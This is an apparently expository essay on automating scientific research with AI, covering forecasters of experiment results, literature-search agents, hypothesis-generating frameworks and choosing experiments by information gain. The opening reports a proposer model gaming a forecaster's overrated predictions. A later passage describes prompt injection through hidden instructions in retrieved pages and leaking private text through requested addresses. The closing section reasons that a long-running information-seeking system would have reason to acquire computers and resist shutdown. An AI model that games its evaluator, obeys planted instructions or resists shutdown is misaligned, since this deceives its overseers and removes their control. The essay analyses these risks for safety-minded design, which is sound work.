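Even when the forecaster isn't rewarded for predicting high gains, screening becomes less reliable if the ideas come from a system trained to score well with it. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained one model to propose changes and rewarded it with the gains that another model predicted. They used predictions because a similar training process could require 25,600 real experiments, costing over $16 million. But as training went on, the proposer favoured ideas that the forecaster overrated. If the forecaster's records stayed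 fixed, its rankings of these proposals eventually became worse than random. Lin and colleagues largely prevented this by regularly running some of the highest-rated proposals and adding the real results to the records.

### Training forecasters without goals

Most of the strongest forecasters in these studies are reasoning models, which developers train partly by reinforcement learning. These models gain nothing from making a particular forecast when someone uses them, but their ability may come from a kind of training that also encourages goals. If so, it would be much harder to get the intelligence without the goals.

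MLE-World is good evidence that the two can be separated. Ko and colleagues trained it only to give a higher probability to what programs had printed in about 497,000 logged runs. No reward depended on whether a program did well. The logs were fixed in advance, so this step also seems to meet LawZero's requirement that training not depend on the effects of the model's answers. The evidence is imperfect because MLE-World began as Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model whose earlier training may have included reinforcement learning.

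Zhao and colleagues got a similar result. They trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 918 logged runs, and it matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves. On a later set of runs it had a skill score of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for Opus 5 and 0.76 for a method that combines many decision trees and has no goals. On reward curves, however, none of the small models they trained on logs could beat a forecast that repeats the last value, even after training on thousands more runs. Opus 5 could, so its broader training may help in a way that training on logs alone does not.

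Training a model to act may make it worse at predicting. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models trained only to predict text with versions that developers had further trained to be helpful assistants, using reinforcement learning on human preferences. The assistants were worse at predicting the next word on every kind of text tested, including chat conversations. Further training on the test material did not close the gap.

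Li and colleagues think this reflects a trade-off between predicting and acting that any model of fixed size must make. A good predictor must keep track of everything that might come next, while a system that writes a long, coherent answer benefits from making its own next steps predictable. When the researchers collected 100 answers to the same question, the assistants kept reusing the same long phrases in the same order, as if working from an outline. Li and colleagues suggest using separate models for predicting and acting.

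The experiments do not establish such a general rule, because they cover only the old models Llama 2 and OLMo and one method of training. Predicting the next word of a web page is also different from predicting the result of an experiment. Later evidence is mixed. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), training on human preferences makes a model's confidence a worse guide to how often it is right, even when its accuracy improves. But *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) found the opposite for reinforcement learning in agents that search for information. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) found that reasoning models recall structured knowledge better than the models they were built from. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards. The most useful test would be to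 have the same model forecast the same experiments before and after reinforcement learning.

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small model to predict the result of each action in a text-based household game. A second version, trained on wrong outcomes, predicted much less accurately (27% against 57%) but succeeded at the game almost as often (35% against 37%). The success rate was 11% before training, and even random rewards raised it to 30%.

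In a second game, based on school science, training on the correct outcomes raised prediction accuracy from 37% to 72%, while success at the tasks stayed below 2%. A model can become much better at predicting without becoming much better at acting, and the reverse. Che and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but they rewarded the model for predictions that matched what happened next, not for bringing about a particular result, so reinforcement learning doesn't always teach a preference about the world.

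### World models inside agents

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals over many steps must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The theorem does not show that intelligence requires goals, because it covers only agents that can already achieve them.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose someone wants to know how often training crashes without warmup, and has an agent that is good at achieving whatever goal it is given. They let it choose between two goals for the next 50 runs, seeing at least 10 crashes or seeing fewer than 10. A competent agent will choose the more likely outcome. By changing the threshold of 10 and noting where the agent switches, they can work out the crash rate its choices imply.

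Richens and colleagues show that the error in a probability P recovered from the agent's choices is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of sub-goals the agent can pursue in a row, and δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For an event with a 50% chance, a perfect agent that can pursue 51 sub-goals in a row must encode the probability to within 0.1. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the maximum error rises to 0.14. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

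The theorem shows that a capable agent must have a world model, but not that a world model must belong to an agent. Richens and colleagues say that systems that only answer questions are essentially world models. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a weather emulator, which can predict how the atmosphere will develop but contains no planner.

For automated research, this means that it may be possible to remove the goals and keep the intelligence, but a system that reliably pursues many long-term goals needs intelligence. Very short-sighted agents are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not have learned a world model.

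The theorem also leaves open how a world model can be learned without acting. The model has to learn from experiments, but someone else can run them. Richens and colleagues trained an agent on the results of random actions, which was enough for an environment with 20 states. Random changes to a training script, however, would mostly produce broken programs. The logs used for MLE-World came from agents trying to do well in the contests, and 59% of their programs still crashed or ran out of time.

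## Searching and summarising the literature

While a forecaster can work from whatever is in its prompt, an AI searching the literature has to find its own material. It therefore needs permission to read, which is a modest affordance. Kong and colleagues count tasks grounded in retrieved documents among those that AI does best. But the best systems still miss many relevant papers, and tests have given conflicting results on whether letting the model choose its own searches helps.

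### A search step by step

Asta Paper Finder is a search tool from Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Its programmers coded the procedure and left only certain judgements to language models, so it is easy to see what each step uses. Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AstaBench*, a set of tests for research agents.

A language model begins by turning the question into search queries, which takes intelligence but no access to tools or data. It separates the subject from conditions such as dates and authors, then phrases the subject in several ways. For the warmup question, it might write "learning-rate warmup in small language models" and "instability early in training".

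The code then sends the queries to a search service, which requires read-only access. Some services match words. Others use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers, and score a document d against a query q by

cos(q, d) = q · d / (|q| |d|)

The score is close to 1 when the model represents the two texts as similar in meaning. Word matching for "warmup" can miss a title that spells it "warm-up", while embeddings can fail to distinguish similar names. In *FlyAOC*, a test in which agents look up fruit-fly genes in 16,898 papers, an agent recovered 49% of the genes' alternative names with word matching and 28% with embeddings alone (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026).

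Judging relevance also takes intelligence. Paper Finder groups the passages it has retrieved by paper, adds any papers that those passages cite, and has a language model grade each paper. It then follows citations from the relevant papers, both to the papers they cite and to the papers that cite them. This step needs a record of the papers already found so that the system doesn't judge them again.

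To look for papers the search has missed, a model writes new queries based on the relevant papers farthest from the existing queries, because these are at the edge of what the search has covered. The cycle repeats until the code counts enough highly relevant papers or reaches a limit on rounds or judgements.

A separate Ai2 program, Scholar QA, writes summaries. It retrieves passages, picks the most relevant and has a language model write a report with in-text citations. The program must keep a record of which passage supports which sentence. Unlike the notes from a long project, this record is needed only until the report is finished.

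### Letting the model choose the next query

The simplest fixed pipeline searches once and answers. A search agent decides what to look up next and when to stop. Paper Finder is in between, because it searches repeatedly but follows rules that its programmers wrote.

The choice of the next query matters because a paper can supply search terms that were missing from the question. One of Zhang and colleagues' agents was looking up a gene called *bicoid stability factor*. A paper it read mentioned that the mammalian version is called LRPPRC, a name that was not in its instructions. Searching for LRPPRC turned up two papers containing four of the facts that expert curators had recorded about the gene. The agent read 16 papers and found seven of them only through later queries of this kind.

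Zhang and colleagues compared a fixed pipeline with two kinds of agent on 100 genes. All used the same model (GPT-5-mini), search tools and limit of 16 papers per gene. The first three result columns show the percentage of the curators' facts that each system recovered, with partial credit for near misses on functions and tissues.

| System | Gene functions | Tissues where active | Other names | Curators' source papers found | Cost per gene |
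|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model without papers | 49.6 | 39.7 | 37.4 | 0% | $0.06 |
| Fixed pipeline | 48.9 | 41.9 | 40.5 | 39.6% | $0.10 |
| Single agent | 47.6 | 48.9 | 49.2 | 36.3% | $0.85 |
| Agent with helpers that read | 53.6 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 40.9% | $0.37 |

The agent with helpers did best, at nearly four times the cost of the pipeline. But it found barely more of the curators' source papers than the pipeline did, so most of its lead probably came from how it used the papers. For example, unlike the pipeline, the agents could retry after matching a finding to the wrong term in the standard vocabulary. Choosing queries made more difference when the systems could read only a few papers. With a limit of four, both agents found about 29% of the source papers and the pipeline found 22%.

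The top row is a removal test in which the model had no papers to read. It matched the pipeline on gene functions, presumably because it had learned many of them in training, but did much worse than the agents on tissues and names. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) points out that the usual search benchmarks rely on collections older than the models under test, so part of every score reflects what the model learned in training.

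Other tests show larger gains from searching in a loop. *AgenticRAG* (2026) compared one search with repeated searches, both with Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions where seeing why a document is relevant takes reasoning. Recall for the top result rose from 8% to 50%, though repeated searching used 2.6 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words). In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues added an agent built on Claude Opus 4.5 to an embedding search. On the same kind of question, the ranking score rose from 38 to 51 out of 100. But their baseline contained no language model, so the gain combines the effects of more intelligence and more freedom.

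### When a pipeline does better

Bragg and colleagues found the opposite for written reports. They compared Scholar QA with a simple agent that had general search tools, and scored both on how well they answered computer-science questions and cited their sources.

| Model | Pipeline score | Pipeline cost | Agent score | Agent cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 | 52.8 | $0.06 |
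| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.2 | $0.39 | 78.3 | $0.39 |
| GPT-5 | 85.9 | $1.10 | 79.8 | $0.37 |

The pipeline's score hardly depends on which model it uses. With the small GPT-4o-mini, it scored 78.5, level with the Claude Sonnet 4 agent, for about one cent a question. Well-designed code can therefore replace much of the model's judgement. The agent's score improved greatly with better models, so with newer ones it may have caught up with the pipeline. Ai2 built both the pipeline and the test.

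The same pattern appeared when the task was only to find papers. Paper Finder scored 39.7 at 6 cents a query, while the best agent, using GPT-5, scored 26.4 at 43 cents, even though Paper Finder used older models, Gemini 2 Flash and GPT-4o. According to Bragg and colleagues, hand-written steps were more reliable and needed fewer model calls than letting the model direct the search, but they planned to make some steps more flexible.

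Sometimes neither approach works well because nobody knows what to ask for. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built *ScholarCatalyst* from the experience of 184 researchers, who identified earlier papers that had advanced their projects or could have done so. Given only the question as it stood at the start, a system had to find those papers among 191,000. An embedding search put 44% of them in its top 20. An agent using GPT-4.1 and the same embedding search managed 42%. (The paper's abstract gives a wider gap, 48% against 42%, but the higher figure comes from a different embedding model.)

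The useful papers were no closer in meaning to the question than related papers that the researchers had rejected. Neither rewording the query nor letting the agent read beyond the abstracts consistently helped. Giving an agent the finished paper's bibliography raised its recall on the projects' main questions from 39% to 74%. An agent can only judge the papers its searches return, so more freedom to search helps little unless it also has a better sense of where to look.

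That sense varies between models. In *ScholarQuest*, Pan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same two tools, one for searching and one for following citations. GPT-5.6 Sol found 65% of the relevant papers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro found 42%. GPT-5.6 Sol made twice as many tool calls, and each of its searches also turned up more new papers, perhaps because it used shorter queries and more varied keywords.

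### What freedom costs

Esfandiarpoor and colleagues measured an average of 107 seconds per query for agentic search, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single embedding search. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) found that agents cost up to 3.6 times as much as a well-designed pipeline and that neither was better overall. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), changing the scaffold (the code around the model) cut the cost of a full benchmark run from $400 to $95 with the same model and the same word-matching search.

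One compromise is to decide how much searching each question deserves. Adaptive-RAG, an older system that *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* discusses, sends 9% of questions to a method that takes 0.35 seconds, 53% to one that takes 3.08 and 38% to one that takes 27.18. The average comes to

0.09 × 0.35 + 0.53 × 3.08 + 0.38 × 27.18 ≈ 12 seconds

which is less than half the time of using the slowest method for everything.

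Reading more papers can also make the answer worse, so a stopping rule protects quality as well as the budget. When Zhang and colleagues raised their best agent's limit from 16 papers to 32, its scores fell by 8 to 9 points on all three tasks. They suggest that the later papers added noise and gave the agent more chances to misuse its tools.

### Citing what the search found

A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist or because it doesn't support the claim. Having the model read sources largely addresses the first problem. *OpenScholar* (2024) reported that GPT-4o often invented references when working alone, and that experts preferred its answers to ones written by other experts in 31% of comparisons. When GPT-4o used OpenScholar's retrieval pipeline, experts preferred its answers in 70% of comparisons.

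The second problem has lasted longer. Commercial "deep research" products search the web at length and write a report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's product and 94% for Claude with search. In another benchmark, with different questions and scoring, the best product scored only 65% for citation quality. Ordinary code can check that a link opens, but checking that the page supports the sentence requires rereading the page, which takes intelligence and a record of where each claim came from.

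### What read-only access allows

AstaBench's literature tools let an agent search passages, fetch papers, list citations and look up authors. None of these actions changes a paper or the database. A bad search wastes time and money, but it can't delete data, as a bad command might in a system that can run code.

Searching the literature can send information outside the system. A researcher who searches for "Muon optimizer without warmup" tells the search provider something about an unpublished idea. On the open web, even an agent that can only read pages may be able to send out private text by including it in the address of a page it requests. Searching a local copy of the literature prevents both. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, giving the agent web search changed its recall by at most one percentage point. But a local copy goes out of date, and the standard benchmarks do not test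 whether a system can keep one current.

Incoming text is a risk as well. A retrieved paper may be wrong, or a web page may contain a hidden instruction to recommend it and ignore its rivals. The model may follow that instruction because it receives its own instructions and the documents in the same stream of text. The possible damage depends on the model's other affordances. If it can only search and answer, the hidden instruction can distort the summary or prompt a revealing query. If it can also run code or send email, the instruction may cause it to do so. The Scientist AI's source tags are one possible defence, because the model should then treat a planted instruction only as something that someone wrote.

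### Whether a search has a goal

A search agent is goal-directed in the narrow sense that it picks queries to make its reading list fuller. Its goal concerns only the content of that list, and the task ends when it delivers the answer. This is much weaker than having the goal of bringing about a particular state of the world, provided that someone else sets the search budget. Without a budget, an agent told to find every relevant paper would always have a reason to keep searching.

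The preference can be stored in different places. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues put it in the prompt, which tells the agent to find all the relevant documents. Paper Finder has it in its code, as a stopping rule. PaperScout has it in the model's weights, because its developers used reinforcement learning to reward finding new relevant papers and penalise repeated calls. PaperScout was the best of the complete search systems that Pan and colleagues tested, and for every 100 papers it looked at, it gained about twice as much recall as the two rival agents. Pan and colleagues think the rewards explain this, though they did not test the same model without them.

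Even a short search needs to keep applying the criteria in the original question. GPT-5.6 Sol found 82% of the relevant papers when the question named a dataset or experimental setting, but only 41% when it set boundaries on what to include. Models sometimes searched for what they were supposed to exclude, and following citations could then lead them further from the question. When one question asked for work on remote replication but not local replication, all three search systems missed all eight correct papers. Code can help by storing the original criteria and having every candidate paper judged against them, as Paper Finder does.

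A preference about what the papers conclude would be more harmful, because someone who wants warmup to work could stop after three favourable papers and cite all of them accurately. A rule that counts relevant papers, whatever they conclude, gives no such reason to stop early.

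## Generating hypotheses

New hypotheses usually start from the papers found in a literature search. A language model can generate a hypothesis from these papers in a single call, without tools or memory of earlier calls. Developers have built elaborate frameworks around that call, in which models criticise their own ideas, debate one another or run tournaments. So far, these frameworks seem to improve individual ideas more than they widen the range of ideas.

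### What a single call does

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses a single model call as the baseline in a large study of AI-generated ideas. The model receives the titles and abstracts of five related papers and is asked to propose one novel, feasible idea. It returns a one-sentence hypothesis, an abstract, a list of experiments and the main risks. Given five papers on learning-rate warmup, for example, it might propose that warmup matters less when training starts with small batches of data.

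The model's answer depends partly on chance, because each word is picked at random according to the probabilities the model has learned. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) treats each call to the model as a draw from its implicit beliefs about which hypotheses are plausible. Repeating the call gives a different but often similar hypothesis. An idea that appears in 1% of answers has about a 10% chance of turning up in ten calls and a 63% chance in a hundred. An idea with a very low probability may never turn up, however good it is. The model therefore has to know enough to produce plausible hypotheses, but something also has to push it away from its most obvious answer.

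### What the frameworks add

A framework replaces the single call with a series of calls. The AI Scientist drafts an idea, then criticises and revises it over five rounds. ResearchAgent finds a problem, develops a method and then designs an experiment. At each stage, a second model scores the candidates and the best one goes forward. In Agent Laboratory, one model plays a postdoc and another plays a PhD student, and they discuss a plan for up to eight turns.

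Co-Scientist, a system from Google, runs a tournament. Several agents propose and review hypotheses, and a ranking agent compares them in pairs by simulating a short scientific debate. Each result changes the two hypotheses' Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. Under the standard formula, hypothesis A should beat hypothesis B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where R is a hypothesis's rating. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. Another agent then tries to improve the top hypotheses, for example by combining two of them.

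Debate between agents seems to improve research proposals. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which three agents, each briefed on a different line of research, revise a shared proposal in response to a critic. For comparison, they gave all three briefings to one agent, which had to choose a problem, write a proposal and revise it in a single response. Claude Opus 4.8 judged the results on 30 topics. The single agent scored 33% overall and 19% for novelty, where 50% would mean the two versions were equally good. However, the full system also made many more model calls, so some of its lead may come from extra revision. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which ideas were right.

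### Breadth, distance and next year's topics

Tang and Yang studied whole collections of ideas instead of judging each idea separately. They ran the single call and the four frameworks above with five language models, using their own reconstruction of Co-Scientist. From 11,520 sets of five seed papers in 155 research areas, they obtained 219,655 usable ideas. They measured the distance between any two ideas or papers as 1 minus their cosine score, which embedding searches also use.

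Breadth is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in the same research area. Distance from the seeds is the distance between each idea and the average of its five seed papers. Coverage is the share of a field's most common keywords in the following year that appear somewhere in a system's ideas. The human comparison for breadth is the seed papers, and for the other two measures it is later papers that cite at least one of the seeds.

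| Source of ideas | Main addition | Breadth | Distance from seeds | Next-year topics covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | None | 0.546 | 0.265 | 33.1% |
| ResearchAgent | Staged planning | 0.570 | 0.313 | 23.4% |
| The AI Scientist | Self-criticism | 0.548 | 0.320 | 32.8% |
| Co-Scientist | Tournament | 0.563 | 0.328 | 28.2% |
| Agent Laboratory | Debate between roles | 0.541 | 0.382 | 25.0% |
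| Human papers | | 0.599 | 0.410 | 36.5% |

Every system's ideas were more similar to each other than the human papers were, and they stayed closer to the seeds than later human work did. The frameworks moved further from the seeds than the single call did. Agent Laboratory closed about 80% of the gap between the single call and the human papers, and the other frameworks closed between 33% and 43%. But no framework covered the next year's topics better than the single call, and three did clearly worse.

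One set of seed papers, on machine learning on graphs (networks of linked points), included a paper on random walks and another on a polynomial method. The single call produced the idea of replacing part of a random-walk method with a polynomial one, and all four frameworks also produced ideas based on random walks, polynomials or both. These ideas were typical. About 90% of all the ideas included a method that was absent from the seed papers, but only 10.5% addressed a new question.

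It is hard to tell which part of a framework moved ideas away from the seeds. Tang and Yang credit literature search, because the single call was the only system that could not retrieve more papers. This difference seriously confounds any comparison of debate or planning with a single call. Search may not be the whole explanation, since the prompts in their supplement include a search step only for The AI Scientist and Co-Scientist, yet Agent Laboratory's ideas moved furthest from the seeds. Agent Laboratory was prompted for an idea "unlike anything seen before", while the single call was prompted for one grounded in the five papers, so the wording alone may explain much of the difference between them.

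The human comparison is also demanding, because a later paper needs to cite only one of the five seeds, perhaps in passing, whereas the models wrote from all five. Coverage rewards agreement with the majority, so a brilliant idea on a neglected subject would score badly.

Four of the five language models were small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. The fifth, GPT-5.4, accounted for only about 1% of the runs, all from 2022 papers. Its ideas were more alike than any other model's and closer to the seeds. Tang and Yang also estimated each idea's impact from the citations of the 20 most similar human papers, and only GPT-5.4 matched later human work by this measure. The estimate is crude, since its correlation with a human paper's own citations is only 0.155. Still, the result suggests that a more capable model may have better ideas without having more varied ones.

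### Google's Co-Scientist in the laboratory

*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Co-Scientist's Elo scores rose across 203 research goals as the system used more computing time, but those scores come from its own tournament. Human experts saw a smaller advantage. On 11 goals, they ranked its output against that of three language models working alone and gave it an average rank of 2.36, the best of the four, compared with the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Laboratory tests are better evidence about a hypothesis than ratings are, and Co-Scientist has had several.

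For the first laboratory test, Co-Scientist suggested existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five of its top 30 suggestions, and three reduced the survival of leukaemia cells in a dish. One of the three, binimetinib, had already shown limited benefit in a trial with leukaemia patients, so that suggestion was not entirely new.

Gottweis and colleagues then asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts picked three, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. It halved survival at a concentration of 10 nanomolar in the most sensitive of four types of leukaemia cell, and at 180 nanomolar in a comparison line of non-leukaemic cells. But two of the other types needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose strong enough to kill those cells would harm the comparison cells first. Co-Scientist also proposed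 seven drug combinations. The drugs mostly reinforced each other in one type of leukaemia cell, but some worked against each other in another type.

The second test concerned liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. In *AI-Assisted Drug Re-Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025) asked Co-Scientist how changes in the packaging and chemical marking of DNA might contribute to the disease. It suggested three drug targets, and drugs against two of them reduced scarring in organoids, tiny pieces of liver tissue grown from stem cells. One of the researchers had picked two other targets from the literature, and drugs against those did not reduce scarring. The result is encouraging, but five targets and one human competitor are too few to show that Co-Scientist chooses better than scientists do.

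In the third test, researchers asked Co-Scientist how a certain kind of mobile DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spreads between very different bacteria. They had already found the answer but not yet published it. Within two days, Co-Scientist's top hypothesis was that the DNA uses tails from many different viruses to get into new hosts, which matched their finding. The match is impressive, but the researchers knew when they wrote the question that it had a good answer, and recognising such questions is part of forming a hypothesis.

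In all three tests, people chose the problem and carried out the experiments. The tests also used only cells and organoids, and Gottweis and colleagues warn that success in these does not guarantee that a drug will work in patients.

### Feedback from data

If the evidence is already in a dataset, a system can test a hypothesis as soon as it proposes one. ExperiGen, built by Sengupta and colleagues, does this with two agents. A generator receives a summary of the dataset, five randomly chosen examples and the hypotheses that have already passed testing. It proposes a new one, for example that counterarguments with citations change more minds. An experimenter turns the hypothesis into something measurable, runs statistical tests on the data and sends back the results with advice on refining the hypothesis.

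In the main comparisons the generator had four attempts at each hypothesis. More attempts mean more chances to succeed by luck, so each attempt had to pass a stricter test. Instead of the usual 5% limit on the probability of getting such a strong result by chance, the limit was

0.05 / 4 = 0.0125

The exchange can help the system reject a false hypothesis. In speeches from the US Congress, the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" seemed to identify Republicans. The generator suggested that the result might depend on which party was in control and prompted the experimenter to account for this. The effect then disappeared, because members of the majority party use the phrase more and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority.

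Sengupta and colleagues removed parts of the system and measured how well the remaining hypotheses predicted new data from a different source. The two tasks were predicting which news headline would attract more readers and spotting fake reviews.

| Version | Headlines: accuracy | Headlines: significant hypotheses | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: significant hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 65.2% | 18 | 85.1% | 16 |
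| Told only whether each hypothesis passed | 60.4% | 9 | 76.8% | 8 |
| No feedback, same number of model calls | 60.2% | 10 | 77.1% | 9 |
| No instruction to be novel | 62.1% | 10 | 79.6% | 9 |
| No example data | 58.6% | 5 | 65.3% | 4 |

Feedback added 5 to 8 percentage points of accuracy, even when the version without feedback made as many model calls. Telling the generator only whether a hypothesis had passed was no better than telling it nothing. The useful feedback was detail, such as the size of an effect or another variable that might explain it. The generator doesn't have to run the tests itself to get this information.

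One of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that centred sign-up forms with a soft shadow would attract more people, also held up outside the dataset. A large consumer brand split its web traffic evenly between its usual design and one based on the hypothesis. The usual design got about 3,400 sign-ups, and the new one got about 15,100.

### Can a language model jump?

Combining known methods in new ways is enough to generate many hypotheses, but perhaps not the most fundamental ones. Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that language models cannot invent the axioms of a new physical theory.

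Zahavy's argument relies on a distinction between deduction, induction and abduction. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If too high a learning rate makes training fail, and this run's rate is too high, then this run will fail. Induction infers the rule from many runs. Abduction proposes an explanation for a surprising result, for example that a run failed perhaps because its learning rate was too high for that stage of training.

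Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted the observations almost perfectly. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to learn from. Einstein instead imagined a physicist in a sealed box accelerating through space. Objects released in the box would seem to fall just as they do on Earth, which suggested that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent.

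Zahavy accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the rest of the theory from assumptions like this one. But coming up with the assumption supposedly requires physical experience, which text cannot provide. Zahavy therefore proposes giving AI a realistic simulation in which it can intervene, for example by cutting a lift's cable to see what happens inside.

The claim that language models are "structurally incapable" of this kind of leap is probably too strong. Co-Scientist's hypothesis about bacteria was an abduction, since it proposed a mechanism to explain why the same mobile DNA turns up in different species. Zahavy also cites ARC-AGI as a test of abductive reasoning. Its puzzles require finding a hidden rule from a few examples. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the benchmark's second version in May 2025. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize results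 quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

AI has also found new constructions in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the best solution to many hard problems. According to Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Coming up with that construction took more than the deduction needed to check the proof.

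Zahavy could reply that a mathematical construction works within existing axioms, whereas Einstein needed new ones. Zahavy also limits the proposal for a simulated physical world to the physical sciences. So the proof does not show whether a language model could have invented general relativity, but it makes it harder to argue that models only recombine what they have read.

Even if Zahavy is right about physics, what is missing may be intelligence rather than a body or a laboratory. Einstein's thought experiment worked because he could predict what someone in the box would observe. Predicting what would happen in an imagined situation is world-modelling, which counts as intelligence here. A simulator might be the best way to teach it, but actions in the simulation need not affect anything outside it.

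### Intelligence and a source of variety

Generating hypotheses mainly requires intelligence and a source of variety. It doesn't require affordances, since a single call with no tools produced ideas that covered the following year's topics at least as well as any framework's. When Ma and colleagues removed retrieval from their system, it still scored 49.5% against the full version, although they think the judge favoured the proposals made without retrieval partly because those drew on older, more familiar work. Search is more clearly useful for checking ideas. Gottweis and colleagues found that letting Co-Scientist's reviewing agent search kept out hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. A forecaster that predicts experimental results could also filter ideas without taking any actions.

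The model does need information about its subject. Without example data, ExperiGen's accuracy on fake reviews fell by 20 percentage points. But a person or a scaffold can put that information in the prompt, along with a list of earlier hypotheses so that the model doesn't repeat them.

The only goal that clearly helped was a narrow one, the instruction to be novel. Without it, ExperiGen's generator kept rewording the two or three most obvious patterns and found about 45% fewer significant hypotheses. This goal is a preference about which ideas to list, and it can be stated in a prompt. Zahavy suggests that deeper inventions may need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured, like Einstein's dissatisfaction with a physics divided between particles and fields. But a system could have even that kind of preference between theories without wanting to change anything in the world.

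Variety is harder to supply. Using several models or frameworks helps only a little. In Tang and Yang's study, the average distance between ideas was 0.554 for AI ideas overall, 0.570 for ideas from different models, and 0.599 for human papers. Changing what the model sees may work better. When Sengupta and colleagues showed ExperiGen the examples that its current hypotheses explained worst, it improved quickly but stalled after 10 to 15 rounds, whereas with randomly chosen examples it was still improving after 30. Ordinary code can choose examples at random, and a person can add variety by suggesting a direction that the model would not have tried.

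## Choosing which experiment to run

A few hypotheses can suggest far more experiments than anyone can run. Choosing among them takes intelligence, because it requires predicting what could be learned from each one. It also seems to require preferring some experiments to others, which makes this stage hard to reconcile with the claim that an AI without goals can do much of science.

### Information gain in bits

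Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an experiment will come out positive with probability p, the entropy of its outcome is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The expected information gain of an experiment is the entropy of its predicted outcome minus the average entropy that would remain if someone revealed which theory was true:

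gain = H(average of p) − average of H(p)

Here p is the chance of a positive result under each theory, and both averages weight the theories by their current probabilities. The second term is noise that no theory can remove, and subtracting it leaves what we can learn about the theories from the result.

This example uses invented probabilities and returns to the two theories of warmup, now at 50% each. One is that warmup lets a network tolerate larger learning rates, and the other is that it only corrects a quirk in the optimizer's first updates. A result is positive if warmup lowers the final loss. Experiment 1 fixes the quirk and then compares training with and without warmup. Experiment 2 makes the same comparison in runs so short that noise hides most of the difference. Experiment 3 leaves the quirk in place, so warmup should help under either theory.

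| Experiment | Chance of a positive result, tolerance theory | Chance of a positive result, quirk theory | Overall chance | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.469 − 0.469 = 0 bits |

A system seeking information picks experiment 1, while one seeking positive results picks experiment 3, which will probably produce a positive result but cannot help decide between the theories. Experiment 2 has short, cheap runs, but it would take at least 19 of them to expect as much information as experiment 1 gives in one. It is therefore the better choice only if each run costs less than a nineteenth as much.

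Experiment 3's score of 0 depends on which theories are on the list. If the list included a third theory, that warmup does nothing, experiment 3 would be a good test of it.

### Whether seeking information is a goal

The system that seeks positive results is goal-directed in the Scientist AI sense, because it favours one possible finding over the other. The information-seeking system doesn't favour either answer to whether warmup works. H(p) equals H(1 − p), so swapping the positive and negative labels would leave all three scores unchanged.

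A system can prefer having an answer to not having it without preferring any particular answer. *Active inference*, a theory that treats perception and action as parts of one process, separates these two kinds of preference. According to *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025), an active inference system rates its possible actions by expected information gain and by value, which depends on the outcomes it prefers. Either term can determine what the system does, so seeking information is a goal in the strict sense.

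How much the goal of gaining information matters for safety depends on how far the system can pursue it. Ranking 20 proposed experiments by their information gain and then stopping is just a calculation, while a system trying to learn as much as possible over many years would have a reason to acquire more computers and avoid being switched off, whatever it hoped to learn.

### The experiment generator

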